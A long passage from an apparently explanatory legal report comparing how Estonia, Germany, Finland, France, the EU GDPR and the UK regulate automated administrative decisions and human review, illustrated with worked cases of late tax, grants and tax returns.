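On the other hand, a repeated error is easier to correct. Once one of the 400 complains successfully, the board can search its records for the other 399 and refund them all, whereas it has no similar way of finding 1,200 scattered human errors. Guidelines on paper can also contain a mistake that every official then copies. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on whether the authority treats a successful complaint as evidence of an error in the program or corrects only the one bill.

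The ministry does not seem to have determined empirically how often each side errs. The faculty complains that the memorandum contains no assessment of possible effects beyond the statement that administrative work will decrease, and no estimate of the cost of running the systems and keeping them secure.

The Tartu lawyers also worry about responsibility. They argue that a human decision belongs to a particular official, while an automated one belongs only to the design of a system. Pilving and Mikiver had taken a slightly different view in 2020, writing that the decision always formally belongs to the authority that uses the algorithm, and that the authority remains legally responsible. Both views may be true, since Jaan knows whom to sue but cannot name anybody who decided that he should pay. An authority could partly address this by having a named official sign the table and the reasons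 for each threshold.

### An official on request

Finally, the ministry argues that a human can always step in, because an official must check the decision if the person concerned wants it. The ministry's case depends heavily on this argument, since it is how the ministry accounts for every circumstance that the table leaves out.

Tartu Ülikool objects that the decisive step is then still automated. The algorithm produces the first decision, and an official becomes involved only if the person affected knows how to contest it and is able to. That person must understand what the decision was based on, which automated decisions often explain only in part or in the abstract.

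Liis's case shows how this could happen. Suppose she did not write in beforehand, and the notice correctly states that she paid 24 days late, was also late last year and owes €48. Nothing in the notice suggests that a hospital stay could make a difference, so she may reasonably conclude that reasons for paying late do not count. A clearer explanation of the rules would reinforce that impression by making them look more complete.

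The authority can fix part of this with little effort by asking every late payer, before it decides, whether illness or anything else prevented them from paying, and telling them that an official will read the answer. Liis's case would then have reached an official if she was well enough to open her post. The faculty would presumably still object that a check on request is not the same as a decision that an official forms from the start. For people who do reply, the difference may be small if the official considers the case afresh. The objection matters mainly for people who had relevant circumstances to report but did not report them.

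### Excluding discretion by law

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". This margin is the latitude that the courts leave to authorities in applying certain undefined terms, for example when examiners mark a paper. Most undefined terms carry no such margin because the courts decide their meaning themselves, so the section does not rule out automation merely because a statute contains an undefined term.

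German tax procedure has a separate code, so a fair comparison needs a different charge, such as a discretionary fee for renewing a licence late. Section 35a would prevent an authority from using the table for that fee without an official, for both Jaan and Liis. Lawyers can apply the exclusion by reading the statute behind the fee, without knowing anything about the software or whether its rule 1 works. But the exclusion applies equally to a €48 charge and a demolition order. Parliament can still allow automation for a particular discretionary power, because special federal provisions override the act.

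The exclusion may also encourage legislatures to abolish the discretion. If a parliament enacted rules 2 to 4 as law, every decision under them would be bound, and the exclusion in section 35a would no longer apply. Liis would then be worse off than with the table, because no official could spare her the fee unless parliament had added a hardship clause.

Covilla, whose fruit vendor appeared earlier, takes the opposite side and argues for allowing AI in discretionary decisions. In the vendor's case, a table could probably set a small fine for a first offence involving one crate of fruit. Closing the shop could take away his livelihood, so an official ought to look at the case whether or not he objects. Both measures are legally discretionary, so a rule based only on whether discretion exists cannot separate them.

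Ülle Madise, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, would probably resist this. In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Tartu lawyers, she said that discretion and creative, lifelike reasoning of decisions are the only ways to reach just and reasonable solutions, and that EU law does not allow people to entrust a machine with solutions that decide a person's fate. Her warning fits closing the shop far better than it fits the fine, and €48 of interest rarely decides a person's fate.

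On 23 September 2026, Austria's National Council voted to let authorities issue written decisions without an official, using either rules or AI, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). Until then, a human had to approve every such decision. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Fee notices are mostly bound decisions, but subsidies often involve discretion. The amendment also covers benefits that people receive without applying for them. The government's explanatory notes name Austria's family allowance as a model for these, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

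The Estonian ministry has narrowed its proposal since the faculty wrote its opinion. The version that the faculty criticised let any authority automate discretionary decisions under a general power. By June 2026, according to committee minutes of the Riigikogu (2026), the ministry was proposing to allow discretionary decisions without an official only where a special statute provides for them. Illimar Pärnamägi, who heads the ministry's public law division, opposed a similar limit for undefined terms. He said that such terms are by nature open to interpretation, and that the limit could block automation even where it would be possible.

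He is probably right that a limit on every undefined term would catch too much, since statutes are full of them. But a limit on discretion alone misses some cases that raise the same problem. Suppose a statute says that the tax board *must* waive the interest if the taxpayer had a good reason for paying late. The board has no discretion, because the consequence is fixed, but somebody has to decide whether nineteen days in hospital, beginning two days after the deadline, are a good reason, and the table still has no field for it.

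### Software that leaves the choice open

A program can also compute everything the law fixes and leave the discretionary choice to an official. *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act Using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato, Rodríguez-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype of this kind, tested on the rules for admitting pupils to schools in the Madrid region.

s(LAW) uses answer set programming, a way of writing rules in logic that allows a set of rules to have more than one solution. For late tax, a programmer could write that the authority charges interest if the payment is late and the authority does not waive it, and that it waives the interest if the payment is late and it does not charge it. An ordinary program might go round in circles here. In answer set programming the pair has exactly two consistent solutions, one in which the authority charges the interest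 and one in which it waives it. The program can return both, each with a chain of reasons that a person can follow.

Liis's official would then receive the calculation of €48, the finding that the payment was 24 days late, and the two lawful outcomes, with neither favoured in the draft. With the table, the official who opens her case instead finds a proposal to charge her in full. Showing both outcomes also makes a failure to exercise discretion less likely, because the official is unlikely to think that only one is available.

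The drawback is that every case that involves a choice needs an official, including Jaan's. For an authority with 40,000 late payments a year, that removes most of the reason for automating them. The two options on the screen also leave out the hospital. If Liis has not told anybody about it, the official will choose between them using the same three facts that the software had.

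## Estonia's bill on automated procedure

Estonia's parliament has received two bills that would add a general rule on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. The first, bill 634 SE, would have let expert systems apply discretionary powers within an authority's internal guidelines. It lapsed when the parliament's term ended, according to *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, a university's opinion on the second bill.

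The late-tax table would probably have fitted under 634 SE, whereas a model trained on past decisions would not.

The second bill, 866 SE, applies regardless of the type of program. According to the Riigikogu, it aims to create a "clear and technology-neutral legal framework" for automated procedures. A learned model could therefore issue decisions too, if the authority meets the conditions. This makes the conditions much more important, especially the one that brings in an official when somebody asks to be heard.

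### The draft of 27 February 2026

The draft opened by giving authorities a general power to make decisions automatically. The Riigikogu describes an automated procedure as one that produces decisions and acts "without direct human intervention".

Authorities had been making automated decisions for years without a general provision. At a hearing of the parliament's constitutional committee on 2 June, according to minutes of the Riigikogu (2026), Helir-Valdor Seeder of the conservative party Isamaa said he had understood that the law did not allow automated decisions, yet land tax and income tax seemed to work that way. Illimar Pärnamägi of the justice ministry replied that existing practice treated automation as permissible if the decision had a legal basis, no statute expressly forbade automation, and the authority met the general requirements for decisions. On that view, the new power mostly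 confirms what authorities already do. It is still worth having, because the absence of a ban is a weak basis for using a program to demand money from people.

The draft then dealt with objections. When a person uses the right to be heard, the automated procedure ends and an official continues it.

Suppose a town pays €1,200 to anyone who replaces an oil boiler and stays in the house for five years. The population register shows that Anu moved out after three years, and the software proposes to reclaim two fifths of the grant, or €480. Anu writes that she changed her registered address while nursing her mother but never gave up the house. Her message ends the automated procedure, so the software can no longer issue the order by itself. An official has to find out where she lived and decide whether she owes anything.

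The town may have no discretion here if its rules fix the repayment once somebody moves out. The switch to an official works the same way for bound and discretionary decisions, which is an advantage because people who want to object rarely know which kind they face.

It also makes no difference whether Anu's point is a good one, because using her right is enough. Officials will therefore have to deal with some hopeless objections. If an agency makes 50,000 decisions a year and 2 per cent of the people concerned respond, its officials have 1,000 cases to handle. At half an hour each, these take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. If 20 per cent respond, the cases take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time officials, so the agency saves money when fewer people respond.

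The draft also counters that temptation by requiring the authority to tell people they have the right to be heard and to explain the criteria for the decision. Either requirement would be weak without the other, since people who get only an explanation may think, as Liis might have, that their reasons do not count.

The duty to explain is harder to meet with a learned model than with a short list of rules. Authorities may therefore return to human-written rules, at least for decisions that somebody is likely to contest.

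The last two parts concern cases the authority has already decided. The draft ruled out automatic reopening of a case and automated decisions on an administrative challenge. Both exclusions make sense because somebody who comes back after a decision usually brings something the program did not have the first time, and running the program again on the old data would only produce the old answer. For a person who missed the hearing, the challenge may also be the first time any official looks at the case.

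### From a check on request to a change of hands

An earlier draft went out for comment at the end of 2025. In the memorandum that the Tartu lawyers criticised, the ministry relied on an official who would check the decision if the person wanted it. The February draft ties the official's involvement to the hearing, which takes place before the decision is made.

The two drafts give the official different tasks. An official who checks a finished decision starts from the software's answer, which stands unless he finds a mistake. If he is continuing an unfinished procedure, he has to make the decision himself, and "I found no mistake" is not quite a reason for ordering Anu to pay €480. How much this matters will depend on what he sees when he opens the file. If the screen shows a completed order and a button for approving it, he may well do the same thing under either draft.

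According to the committee's minutes of 4 June, the clause by then contained both a right to personal contact with somebody acting for the authority and a right to be heard. Under the February formula only the hearing ends the automated procedure, but the two are easy to confuse. Anu might telephone to ask where the €480 figure comes from, which is contact, and then mention her mother, which is stating her case and falls under the right to be heard. If the official records the call as a request for information, the software can still issue the order the next morning, even though Anu has good reason to think that somebody has listened to her.

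It is also unclear whether correcting data counts as a hearing. Suppose the town's website lets Anu amend the dates of her stay at her mother's, and the program recalculates the debt. If this is a hearing, an official must take over whenever somebody fixes a typing error, but if it isn't, the town could turn most objections into form fields and keep its officials out of them. The procedure act defines a hearing broadly, so the first reading is probably closer to the law. Authorities will be tempted to adopt the second because the first takes more of their officials' time.

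A small amendment settled who holds these rights. The bill had given them to a party to the procedure *or* an applicant, and required the authority to inform one *or* the other. On 4 June the committee replaced "or" with "and" in both places, according to the Riigikogu minutes. Helin Leichter, an adviser to the committee, explained that the change came from a language editor's remarks and was meant to make clear that both have the right to a hearing and that the authority must tell both about it. With "or", an authority handling a building permit could have argued that it had done its duty by writing to the applicant and not to a neighbour who opposed the permit.

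### Procedures that the authority starts itself

In the consultation on the drafts, the Supreme Court brought up procedures that an authority starts on its own initiative. An applicant knows that a case exists because she started it, and the authority can print a notice on the application form. The town itself started the procedure to reclaim part of Anu's grant, so unless it writes to her first, she will learn of the case only when she receives the order.

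These cases are easier in one way, because nobody is waiting for the order and the town loses little by giving Anu two weeks to reply before the software may continue. Annual taxes are different because the authority starts those cases too, but for a very large number of people. Writing to every land-tax payer before sending the notice would double the correspondence, and most recipients would have nothing to say about a tax calculated by multiplication. It would probably be better to show the address, the land value and the incentives in the tax board's online service some weeks before the notices go out, with a visible way to dispute each item.

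The parliamentary committee also sought opinions on the bill from the association of cities and municipalities, the Data Protection Inspectorate, the Supreme Court, the Chancellor of Justice's office and the University of Tartu. Only the Supreme Court sent one, and by then its main concern was a different issue, the form of an automated decision.

### The instant decision

The tax authority pointed out that an instant decision leaves no time to object, which may be the hardest practical problem with the switch. If a taxpayer submits a refund claim at 10:00:00 and the software issues its decision at 10:00:02, she has only two seconds to use her right to stop the automated procedure.

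This does not matter for many such decisions, and the procedure act may not even require a hearing. A claimant who asks for €600 and receives it rarely has anything to object to. The problem arises when the software grants her only €450 because an employer has reported a different figure. She then receives €150 less than she claimed, based on information she may never have seen.

The authority could hold back every decision for two weeks. But if 100,000 people claimed refunds and 2,000 were due to receive less than they asked for, the other 98,000 would wait two weeks for money that nobody disputes, even though the reform is meant to speed things up.

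It could also ask on the claim form whether there is anything an official should consider. This takes no extra time, but people would have to object before they know the outcome. The taxpayer cannot dispute her employer's figure if she learns about it only from the decision.

A better arrangement would separate the two groups. The software would immediately pay the claims it accepts in full. For the others, it would show the taxpayer the €450, the employer's figure and the difference, then wait for her to accept the result or ask for an official. The authority would need no new technology, because the program already identifies the claims it is about to cut, and only the 2,000 would have to wait.

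Even then, a taxpayer who needs the money this week may accept €450 she thinks is wrong, because she would get it today, while an official may take a month. The authority could reduce this pressure by paying the undisputed €450 immediately and leaving only the disputed €150 to the official. That would require two decisions on one claim, which the law on refunds would have to allow.

Separating the groups also misses people who ask for too little. If the taxpayer has forgotten a deduction worth €80, the software grants her whole claim within two seconds and nothing appears wrong. A hearing with an official probably would not have revealed the deduction either, because an official can learn little from a form that looks complete. The realistic remedy is for the tax board to search its own data for deductions that people have missed.

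Finally, the authority could leave the instant decision as it is and rely on the administrative challenge, where the February draft guaranteed an official. But a formal challenge takes a taxpayer more effort than replying to a message, and many people would not bother for €150. The challenge therefore cannot fully replace the switch, even though both lead to an official.

### When exactly has the authority decided?

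The switch works only before the decision, so there has to be a recognisable moment at which the authority decides. The committee spent much of its time on the electronic seal, which bears on identifying that moment. An electronic seal ties a document to an institution, as a digital signature ties it to a person. A computer system adds the seal automatically, without anyone having to enter a PIN.

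An early version of the bill required a seal on every automated decision. The ministry dropped the requirement because, Pärnamägi said, the procedure act already regulated seals for electronic documents in general. The Supreme Court wanted it restored. Ivo Pilving, who heads the court's administrative law chamber and co-wrote the kratt article, told the committee about parents who apply for a kindergarten place and receive what looks like ordinary correspondence. They may not realise that it is a final decision and that the time for contesting it has therefore begun to run. His colleague Stefan Vingerfeld added that a seal could show which authority had made the decision and when, and that nobody had altered the text since.

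A parent who mistakes a final refusal for a first reply will think she is still taking part in a hearing. She writes back, expects an official to continue the case, and finds out five weeks later that she has missed the deadline to challenge the refusal.

Pärnamägi answered that many decisions now start as data and become documents only later, if at all. According to the minutes of the Riigikogu for 4 June, he showed the committee slides of a motor vehicle tax decision. The database held the decision's content, addressee, date and payment deadlines, and this was enough for the decision to count as valid. The system created and sealed a file only when somebody downloaded it, much as an online bank adds its mark to a statement on request.

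Ando Kiviberg, the committee's chairman, pointed out that a seal the system adds at download may not show when the authority made its decision. If the database records Anu's order on 1 June and she downloads it on 20 June, the seal is dated 20 June. Pärnamägi replied that the act requires every decision to state its date anyway, and that entering a false one would be forgery, a crime. That protects Anu against a dishonest authority, but less well against a muddled database in which a proposal and a decision look the same on the screen, even if the date is right.

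The committee voted six to one for a compromise under which an automated decision must carry the seal unless the procedure act allows the authority to announce it informally. According to Pärnamägi, the act gives authorities more freedom in how they announce favourable decisions, so the exception will mostly matter for those. Priit Sibul of Isamaa, who preferred the bill's existing wording, as did the ministry, cast the one vote against. Nobody had worked out what sealing would cost. Erik Janson, who explained the technology to the committee, said an estimate would require analysing every information system that issues decisions, and that the change could mean a good deal of development work.

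### Discretion under the adopted rule

The government considered the general power in the February draft too wide. When ministers discussed the bill, they added a paragraph requiring a special statute before software could decide cases involving discretion or an undefined legal term without an official. The justice minister later reconsidered the part about undefined legal terms, and on 26 May the ministry proposed new wording that left it out. Pärnamägi told the committee that the expression "undefined legal term" was itself "a bit undefined", and that even a word as plain as "document" can leave room for interpretation.

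Isamaa wanted a flat prohibition instead. The three positions compare as follows.

| Version | Decisions involving discretion | Decisions involving an undefined term |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as the government introduced it | Only where a special statute provides for it | Only where a special statute provides for it |
| Ministry's amendment | Only where a special statute provides for it | Under the general power |
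| Isamaa's amendment | Never without an official | Never without an official |

Seeder defended the prohibition on principle, arguing that people, not machines, must make discretionary decisions. Pärnamägi said there were no exact statistics but estimated that most Estonian administrative decisions involve discretion or an undefined term, so the amendment would prevent most decisions from being automated. Seeder largely accepted the estimate but still thought the principle belonged in the statute.

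The estimate is also awkward for the government's own text. If discretion is so common, requiring a special statute each time makes the general power much narrower than its wording suggests. Pärnamägi confirmed that parliament would have to go through the sectoral statutes one by one. Pipi-Liis Siemann, a member of the committee, asked him for examples of discretionary decisions that a machine could take. He answered that it was possible in principle in any field, provided the authority had a program capable of making the reasoned choices. His answer did not include an example, and the committee might reasonably have wanted at least one.

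Pilving said that some elements of officials' discretion in issuing forest felling permits are already automated, and that officials work within instructions anyway. He sounds more open to automating discretion than he did in 2020, when he and Mikiver thought fully defined algorithms unsuited to discretionary decisions. He now cared less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether the people concerned keep their rights, including the right to be heard and to put forward their reasons. He advised parliament to be "moderately bold".

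Kiviberg disagreed in principle and wanted a person to keep making the decision. Both could support the ministry's amendment because it lets parliament return to the question for each statute. If Pilving is right, the switch to an official provides most of the protection, and a special statute for late-payment interest could be short. The software would apply the published rules, and an official would take over the case of anyone who speaks up. On Kiviberg's view, the switch is not enough, because a machine would still exercise discretion over people who say nothing.

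The committee adopted the ministry's amendment on 4 June by six votes to none, with Sibul abstaining, and rejected Isamaa's by six to one. The new paragraph applies only where nobody acting for the authority intervenes directly. An authority may therefore still use software to prepare a discretionary decision for an official without a special statute.

The paragraph's effect on taxes is less clear. The 2019 provision on automated tax decisions is arguably already the special statute that the new paragraph requires, but its drafters did not mean it to cover discretion, and the required statute must set out the cases and the procedure. A tax board that wanted to run the late-tax table would be safer asking parliament for a provision about interest.

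The general power to automate decisions now covers undefined terms. If the town's rules spare people who left the house "for a compelling reason", the software may apply those words to Anu without a special statute. Her protection then depends entirely on the hearing and on whether she can tell from the town's letter that nursing a parent could count.

### The vote on 17 June 2026

Parliament passed 866 SE on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, according to the sitting record of the Riigikogu (2026). It was one of 28 acts passed that day. The parliament's announcement mentions the duty to inform people, so that they know why the authority is making a decision and how to challenge it, but not the point at which an official takes over.

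The announcement also omits the final wording and the starting date, so the committee's amendments of 4 June are the best guide to what parliament adopted. Under the Estonian constitution, the president proclaims an act before it is published, and the act takes effect on the tenth day after publication unless it sets another date.

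## How other laws bring in an official when someone objects

Under Estonia's hearing clause, a person can bring in an official after learning what the authority intends and before it decides. Under other laws, a person can do this earlier, on the tax return itself, or later, after the software has issued the decision.

### An entry on the tax return

Section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code allows tax offices to assess income tax entirely by software, as long as there is no reason for an official to work on the individual case. (Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976) reproduces the German text as amended to February 2026.) One such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in a designated field on the return. Section 150(7) requires this field on every return that can lead to a fully automated assessment, so that taxpayers can enter information they think calls for an official.

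A reform of July 2016 that aimed to automate most assessments introduced the field. Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, who write for the consultancy PwC, describe the field as the taxpayer's way to trigger a manual check.

Suppose Petra files her 2025 income tax return on 10 June 2026. Her employer has reported wages of €48,000, but Petra believes that €3,000 of this repaid her travel costs and should not be taxed. At a marginal rate of 30 per cent, €900 of tax is in dispute.

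If Petra enters nothing, the employer's figure counts as her own statement under section 150(7), provided that the form marks it as reported data or she could retrieve it electronically. The software then taxes her on €48,000, and no official sees the return unless something else brings one in. The tax administration's risk software must pick some returns at random, and any that look suspicious, for officials to examine, but a return that matches the employer's figure is unlikely to look suspicious.

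If Petra enters €45,000 and explains the travel costs in the field, an official has to consider her explanation before the office can assess her tax. She doesn't need to prove anything at this stage. The official may ask for receipts, accept her figure or tax her on the full €48,000, and the assessment is semi-automated in each case.

An official could decide only the disputed €3,000 and leave the rest of the return to the software, because the German text allows automation *soweit* ("to the extent that") there is no reason for an official to step in. This takes the office less work than Estonia's rule, under which automation ends and an official continues the procedure. But an official who looks only at the disputed line may miss a related mistake elsewhere, such as travel costs that Petra has also deducted.

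Petra also has to act before the machine processing finishes, because under section 155(4) the office has made its decision at that point, even if the notice arrives later. If the processing ends on 24 June and the notice reaches her on 1 July, a letter she writes on 26 June is too late to stop the automated assessment, although she could not have known that. A letter on 20 June might have been enough, because the entry in the field is only the law's main example of a reason to involve an official.

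Petra objects when she files, so the field works even if the assessment is instant. But this means she has to object before seeing the result. She can look up what her employer reported, but not how the software will treat an unusual expense.

### What people write in the field

Taxpayers can use the field not only for questions of fact but also to ask the office to examine a particular legal question more closely, according to *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, a notice from the federal chamber of tax advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer). Petra could accept every figure and still ask for an official because she thinks the office's usual reading of the travel-cost rules is wrong. The chamber found such fields on the main income tax form for 2017 and on the new forms for advance VAT returns.

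Some tax advisers used the field for disclaimers instead. They wrote that they could not guarantee to know every official interpretation, that they rejected all civil and criminal liability for a wrong assessment, or that liability passed to the tax office. In *Elektronische Abgabe der Steuererklärung*, a letter from the finance ministry to the chamber, Misera (2019) replied that such disclaimers have no procedural significance, a position the ministry had agreed with the tax authorities of the German states.

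The ministry's position is sensible, because if advisers pasted the same disclaimer into every return they prepared, officials would have to open all of them and would find nothing to examine. But a person or a filter then has to separate disclaimers from real requests. Under the law, the taxpayer judges what calls for an official, so an office that discarded entries because they looked weak would be taking that judgement away from her.

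An entry can also work against the person who makes it. Zumwinkel and colleagues describe a common case in which someone files a return for the first time and discloses a problematic matter in it. An official who looks at the matter may then raise the tax. Petra has little to fear over her travel costs, but a taxpayer with a doubtful deduction may prefer to leave the field empty and hope that the software accepts the deduction.

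### Late returns and discretion

Tax assessments are mostly bound decisions, so discretion rarely arises. The penalty for filing late is an exception. Petra's brother Uwe owes €4,800 for 2025 on top of the tax already withheld, and his return is due on 31 July 2026. If he files on 20 September, the office *may* charge a penalty, but it must not if he plausibly explains that the delay was excusable.

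If Uwe waits until 20 March 2027, more than 14 months will have passed since the end of the tax year, and the office *must* charge him a penalty. The rate is 0.25 per cent of the outstanding tax for each month begun, which would be €12 a month, but the minimum is €25 a month. Eight months will have begun since July, so he will owe €200. Section 152(11) lets software alone set this mandatory penalty. It gives no such permission for the September penalty, which suggests that an official should decide that one.

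As the earlier late-tax example anticipated, the German legislature has turned a choice here into a fixed rule that software can apply. Liis's hospital stay could excuse a late return in September, but would not directly prevent the penalty in March. It could still prevent it indirectly, because the tax office can extend the filing deadline retroactively, and the mandatory penalty then no longer applies. But somebody has to ask for the extension, and a notice that only multiplies €25 by eight doesn't mention this option.

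The Fiscal Code also allows software to attach conditions or reservations to an assessment if the federal finance ministry or the highest tax authority of a state has ordered this in a general instruction. Senior officials then exercise the discretion once for everybody, much as with the late-tax table. A taxpayer whose case does not fit the instruction can use the field.

### A fact that the software would miss

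German authorities outside taxation often have no such field. Section 24(1) of the federal Administrative Procedure Act applies to them instead. Under it, an authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must consider facts the person concerned supplies if they matter to the individual case and the automated procedure would not have established them.

For example, a federal office might charge €60 a year for each registered radio transmitter. Ms Brandt has registered three, and the software prepares a bill for €180. She writes that a fire destroyed one of them in January. The software would not have detected this because the register does not record fires, so the office has to consider her letter before it sends the bill.

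The software could reduce the bill to €120 without an official if the office's website had a box for destroyed transmitters. How often section 24(1) brings in an official therefore depends on how many unusual facts the authority's forms have fields for.

Section 24(1) covers only facts, so it would not require anything special of the office if Ms Brandt wrote that €60 was outrageous or that the office had misread the fee rules. In Estonia, using her right to be heard would be enough to bring in an official. The difference may be smaller in practice, because somebody usually has to read a letter to find out whether it contains a fact.

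A more serious weakness is that section 28 of the same act lets an authority skip the hearing when it issues decisions with automatic equipment. Ms Brandt has a right to have the fire considered, but she may not learn of the bill until it arrives. The duty to consider such facts helps people who write in unprompted or fill in an application form much more than it helps those against whom the authority starts the procedure.

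Section 35a, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, excludes discretionary decisions from full automation, and section 24(1) does not change that. Section 31a of Germany's code of social procedure goes further, allowing fully automated benefit decisions as long as there is no reason to involve an official. It adds the same duty to consider individual facts but does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. A benefit office can therefore use the kind of test that tax offices use, but its claimants have no general right to a field like Petra's.

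### An application the form will not accept

All these devices assume that people can get their objection to the authority. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli tests that assumption with an invented case based on Dutch experience, and compares how lawyers in different countries would treat it. Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner, applies on a government platform for a bonus to cover her pandemic losses. The platform shows a page stating that she is not eligible, without giving a reason. She cannot correct the application, withdraw it or submit another. When she asks the office, it tells her that the page was a formal refusal.

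The applicant may have made a typing error. A comment field would have helped only if she could have reached it, and a duty to consider her comments would be useless if the platform accepted no further input. An authority that wants to rely on early objections therefore has to let people submit applications that its software classifies as hopeless.

Many of the lawyers in Conticelli's comparison were willing to treat the page itself as a decision. This gives Mrs Ratatouille something to contest, although her time to do so may already be running, as with the Estonian kindergarten parents.

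### Human intervention under Article 22

The three rights usually associated with Article 22 of the GDPR are the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. The wording of Article 22(3) grants them only when the decision was necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consented to it. Neither is the usual basis for a tax notice or a decision to reclaim a grant.

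Public authorities normally rely on Article 22(2)(b) instead. It permits a solely automated decision if EU or national law authorises it and sets out "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. It doesn't list those measures, but in SCHUFA the Court of Justice read it together with the regulation's preamble and held that they must include at least the same three rights.

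The result for the citizen is nearly the same, but the safeguards have to be set up differently. A bank can offer its customer a human review under its own procedures, but a public authority needs a law that both permits the automation and provides the safeguards. An internal circular promising that somebody will look at complaints is therefore not enough by itself. The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22 would have kept this requirement for authorities. The member states' draft compromise left the proposal out, and the article stands unchanged for now.

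Petra uses her right to express a view when she explains the travel costs, and her right to contest when she claims that the assessment is wrong. The third right, human intervention, means that a person deals with her objection, so a form that only software processes would give her the first two rights but not the third.

The GDPR sets no deadline for a person to request human intervention and does not require her to give reasons. The authority must tell her within one month what it has done, but can take two further months if the request is complicated. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime. It also does not exclude discretionary decisions, and lets the law that authorises the automation settle whether they can be automated.

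The lack of a deadline for requesting human intervention can conflict with national time limits. Suppose a national law gives people thirty days to challenge a decision, and someone requests human intervention after four months. The authority can hardly refuse to review the decision, but national law may no longer allow the official to change it because it has become final. A sensible authorising law would specify whether a request for human intervention counts as a challenge and set a deadline for the request.

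### An ordinary challenge to a tax notice

If Petra left the field empty, she can still object to the notice within one month of receiving it. The period starts only if the notice explains how, where and by when to object. If the explanation is missing or wrong, she generally has a year. She can object in writing, electronically or in person at the office. She should state the facts and evidence in her favour, but she doesn't have to give reasons for the objection to be valid.

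The tax office must then re-examine the whole case, and it may increase her tax. Before increasing it, the office must warn her, explain why and let her comment, and she can withdraw the objection before the office rules on it. Even so, somebody who is unsure about another part of her return may decide that €900 is not worth the risk.

Petra's objection will usually bring in an official, because the duty to re-examine everything is hard to fulfil without one. The Fiscal Code does not expressly require this, though. Software may also correct or amend assessments, so if Petra's employer sends in a new figure of €45,000, the program could settle her objection without an official, and she would have little reason to complain.

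If a top court has decided a legal question, the Code also lets the highest tax authorities publish a general order rejecting every pending objection that depends on that question. Officials issue the order, but none of them has to review Petra's file. The people concerned then have a year to go to court.

### Review as a condition of automation

Finland adopted general rules on automated decisions in 2023, after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the legal basis of automated tax decisions in 2019. The ombudsman's involvement was typical of the region, where researchers working for the Nordic Council of Ministers noticed that ombudsmen took the leading role in overseeing digital administration and courts were largely absent.

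Under chapter 8b of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 May 2023, an authority may automate a decision about an individual only if that person can ask for a review free of charge. Software may not decide the review. In most countries, lawmakers permit automation first and then consider how people can complain about it.

Someone who wants a review usually has thirty days to ask for it and must identify the decision, say what change they want and give reasons. This takes more effort than Petra's entry in a field, but the person knows the result and can respond to it. Finnish authorities generally may not enforce a decision until it is final, but many exceptions apply, including for taxes and benefits, which are among the areas with the most automated decisions.

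Under the act, software may decide a matter if the authority has judged in advance that nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration. It may also issue the decision if an official has already considered the points that do. In a Finnish version of Liis's case, an official could decide only whether the hospital stay excuses the delay, and the software would then calculate the interest and send the notice. By the definitions used here, that decision is semi-automated if the official examined and settled the point that mattered.

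A possible weakness is that the authority makes the advance judgement itself. If it thinks lateness never requires individual consideration, it can write that into the rules, and nobody will disagree until someone asks for a review. The rules do have to come from people. Finnish law does not let an authority decide cases automatically on the basis of a model learned from data, whereas Estonia's technology-neutral clause does not rule this out.

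### A challenge that software may not decide

Under article 47 of France's 1978 data protection act, as amended, authorities may issue fully automated individual decisions but may not decide an administrative challenge by machine alone. A fully automated decision is void unless it states that an algorithm produced it. The authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm worked in their case.

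The Constitutional Council accepted these rules in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, partly because the person can always challenge an automated decision and the authority cannot answer the challenge with an algorithm alone. It also inferred from the duty to explain that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of whoever is responsible for the processing.

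This excludes a system that keeps learning from new cases and changing its criteria. It less clearly excludes a model that developers train once, test and then leave unchanged, because that model does not revise its rules while in use. The authority would still have to explain how the model reached a particular result, which may be the harder condition to meet with a large model. If the authority cannot disclose the algorithm's main principles because they are secret, it must not base a decision solely on the algorithm.

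The Council read the French act as permitting only the application of criteria that the authority had defined in advance, although the act does not expressly exclude discretion. This is similar to the late-tax table. Anything the authority failed to foresee can be considered only once someone challenges the decision.

If a town refuses an applicant, Camille, a €600 grant on 3 March, she ordinarily has two months to ask it to reconsider. If she asks on 2 April, her request interrupts the two-month period for bringing a court case, so she can still go to court. The request needs no particular wording, and it does not suspend the decision.

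However, an older rule leaves a gap in her protection. If a French authority does not reply to a challenge within two months, its silence generally counts as a rejection. If nobody has opened Camille's request by 2 June, it fails. The town has not broken the ban, because no machine has decided her challenge, but no official has considered it either. She can take the town to court, but that is a lot to ask of somebody over €600.

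### Automation without prior authorisation

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, and the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A significant decision of this kind no longer needs one of the three justifications in the EU's Article 22(2). The main exception is in Article 22B, which keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A British authority must still have the power to make the decision, but data protection law no longer requires a specific authorisation to make it by software.

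Article 22C provides the safeguards instead. The authority must inform people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whether or not the person has a contract with the authority or has given consent. For public decisions, the British text is more direct than the EU's, under which people must look for their rights in national law and the case law of the Court of Justice.

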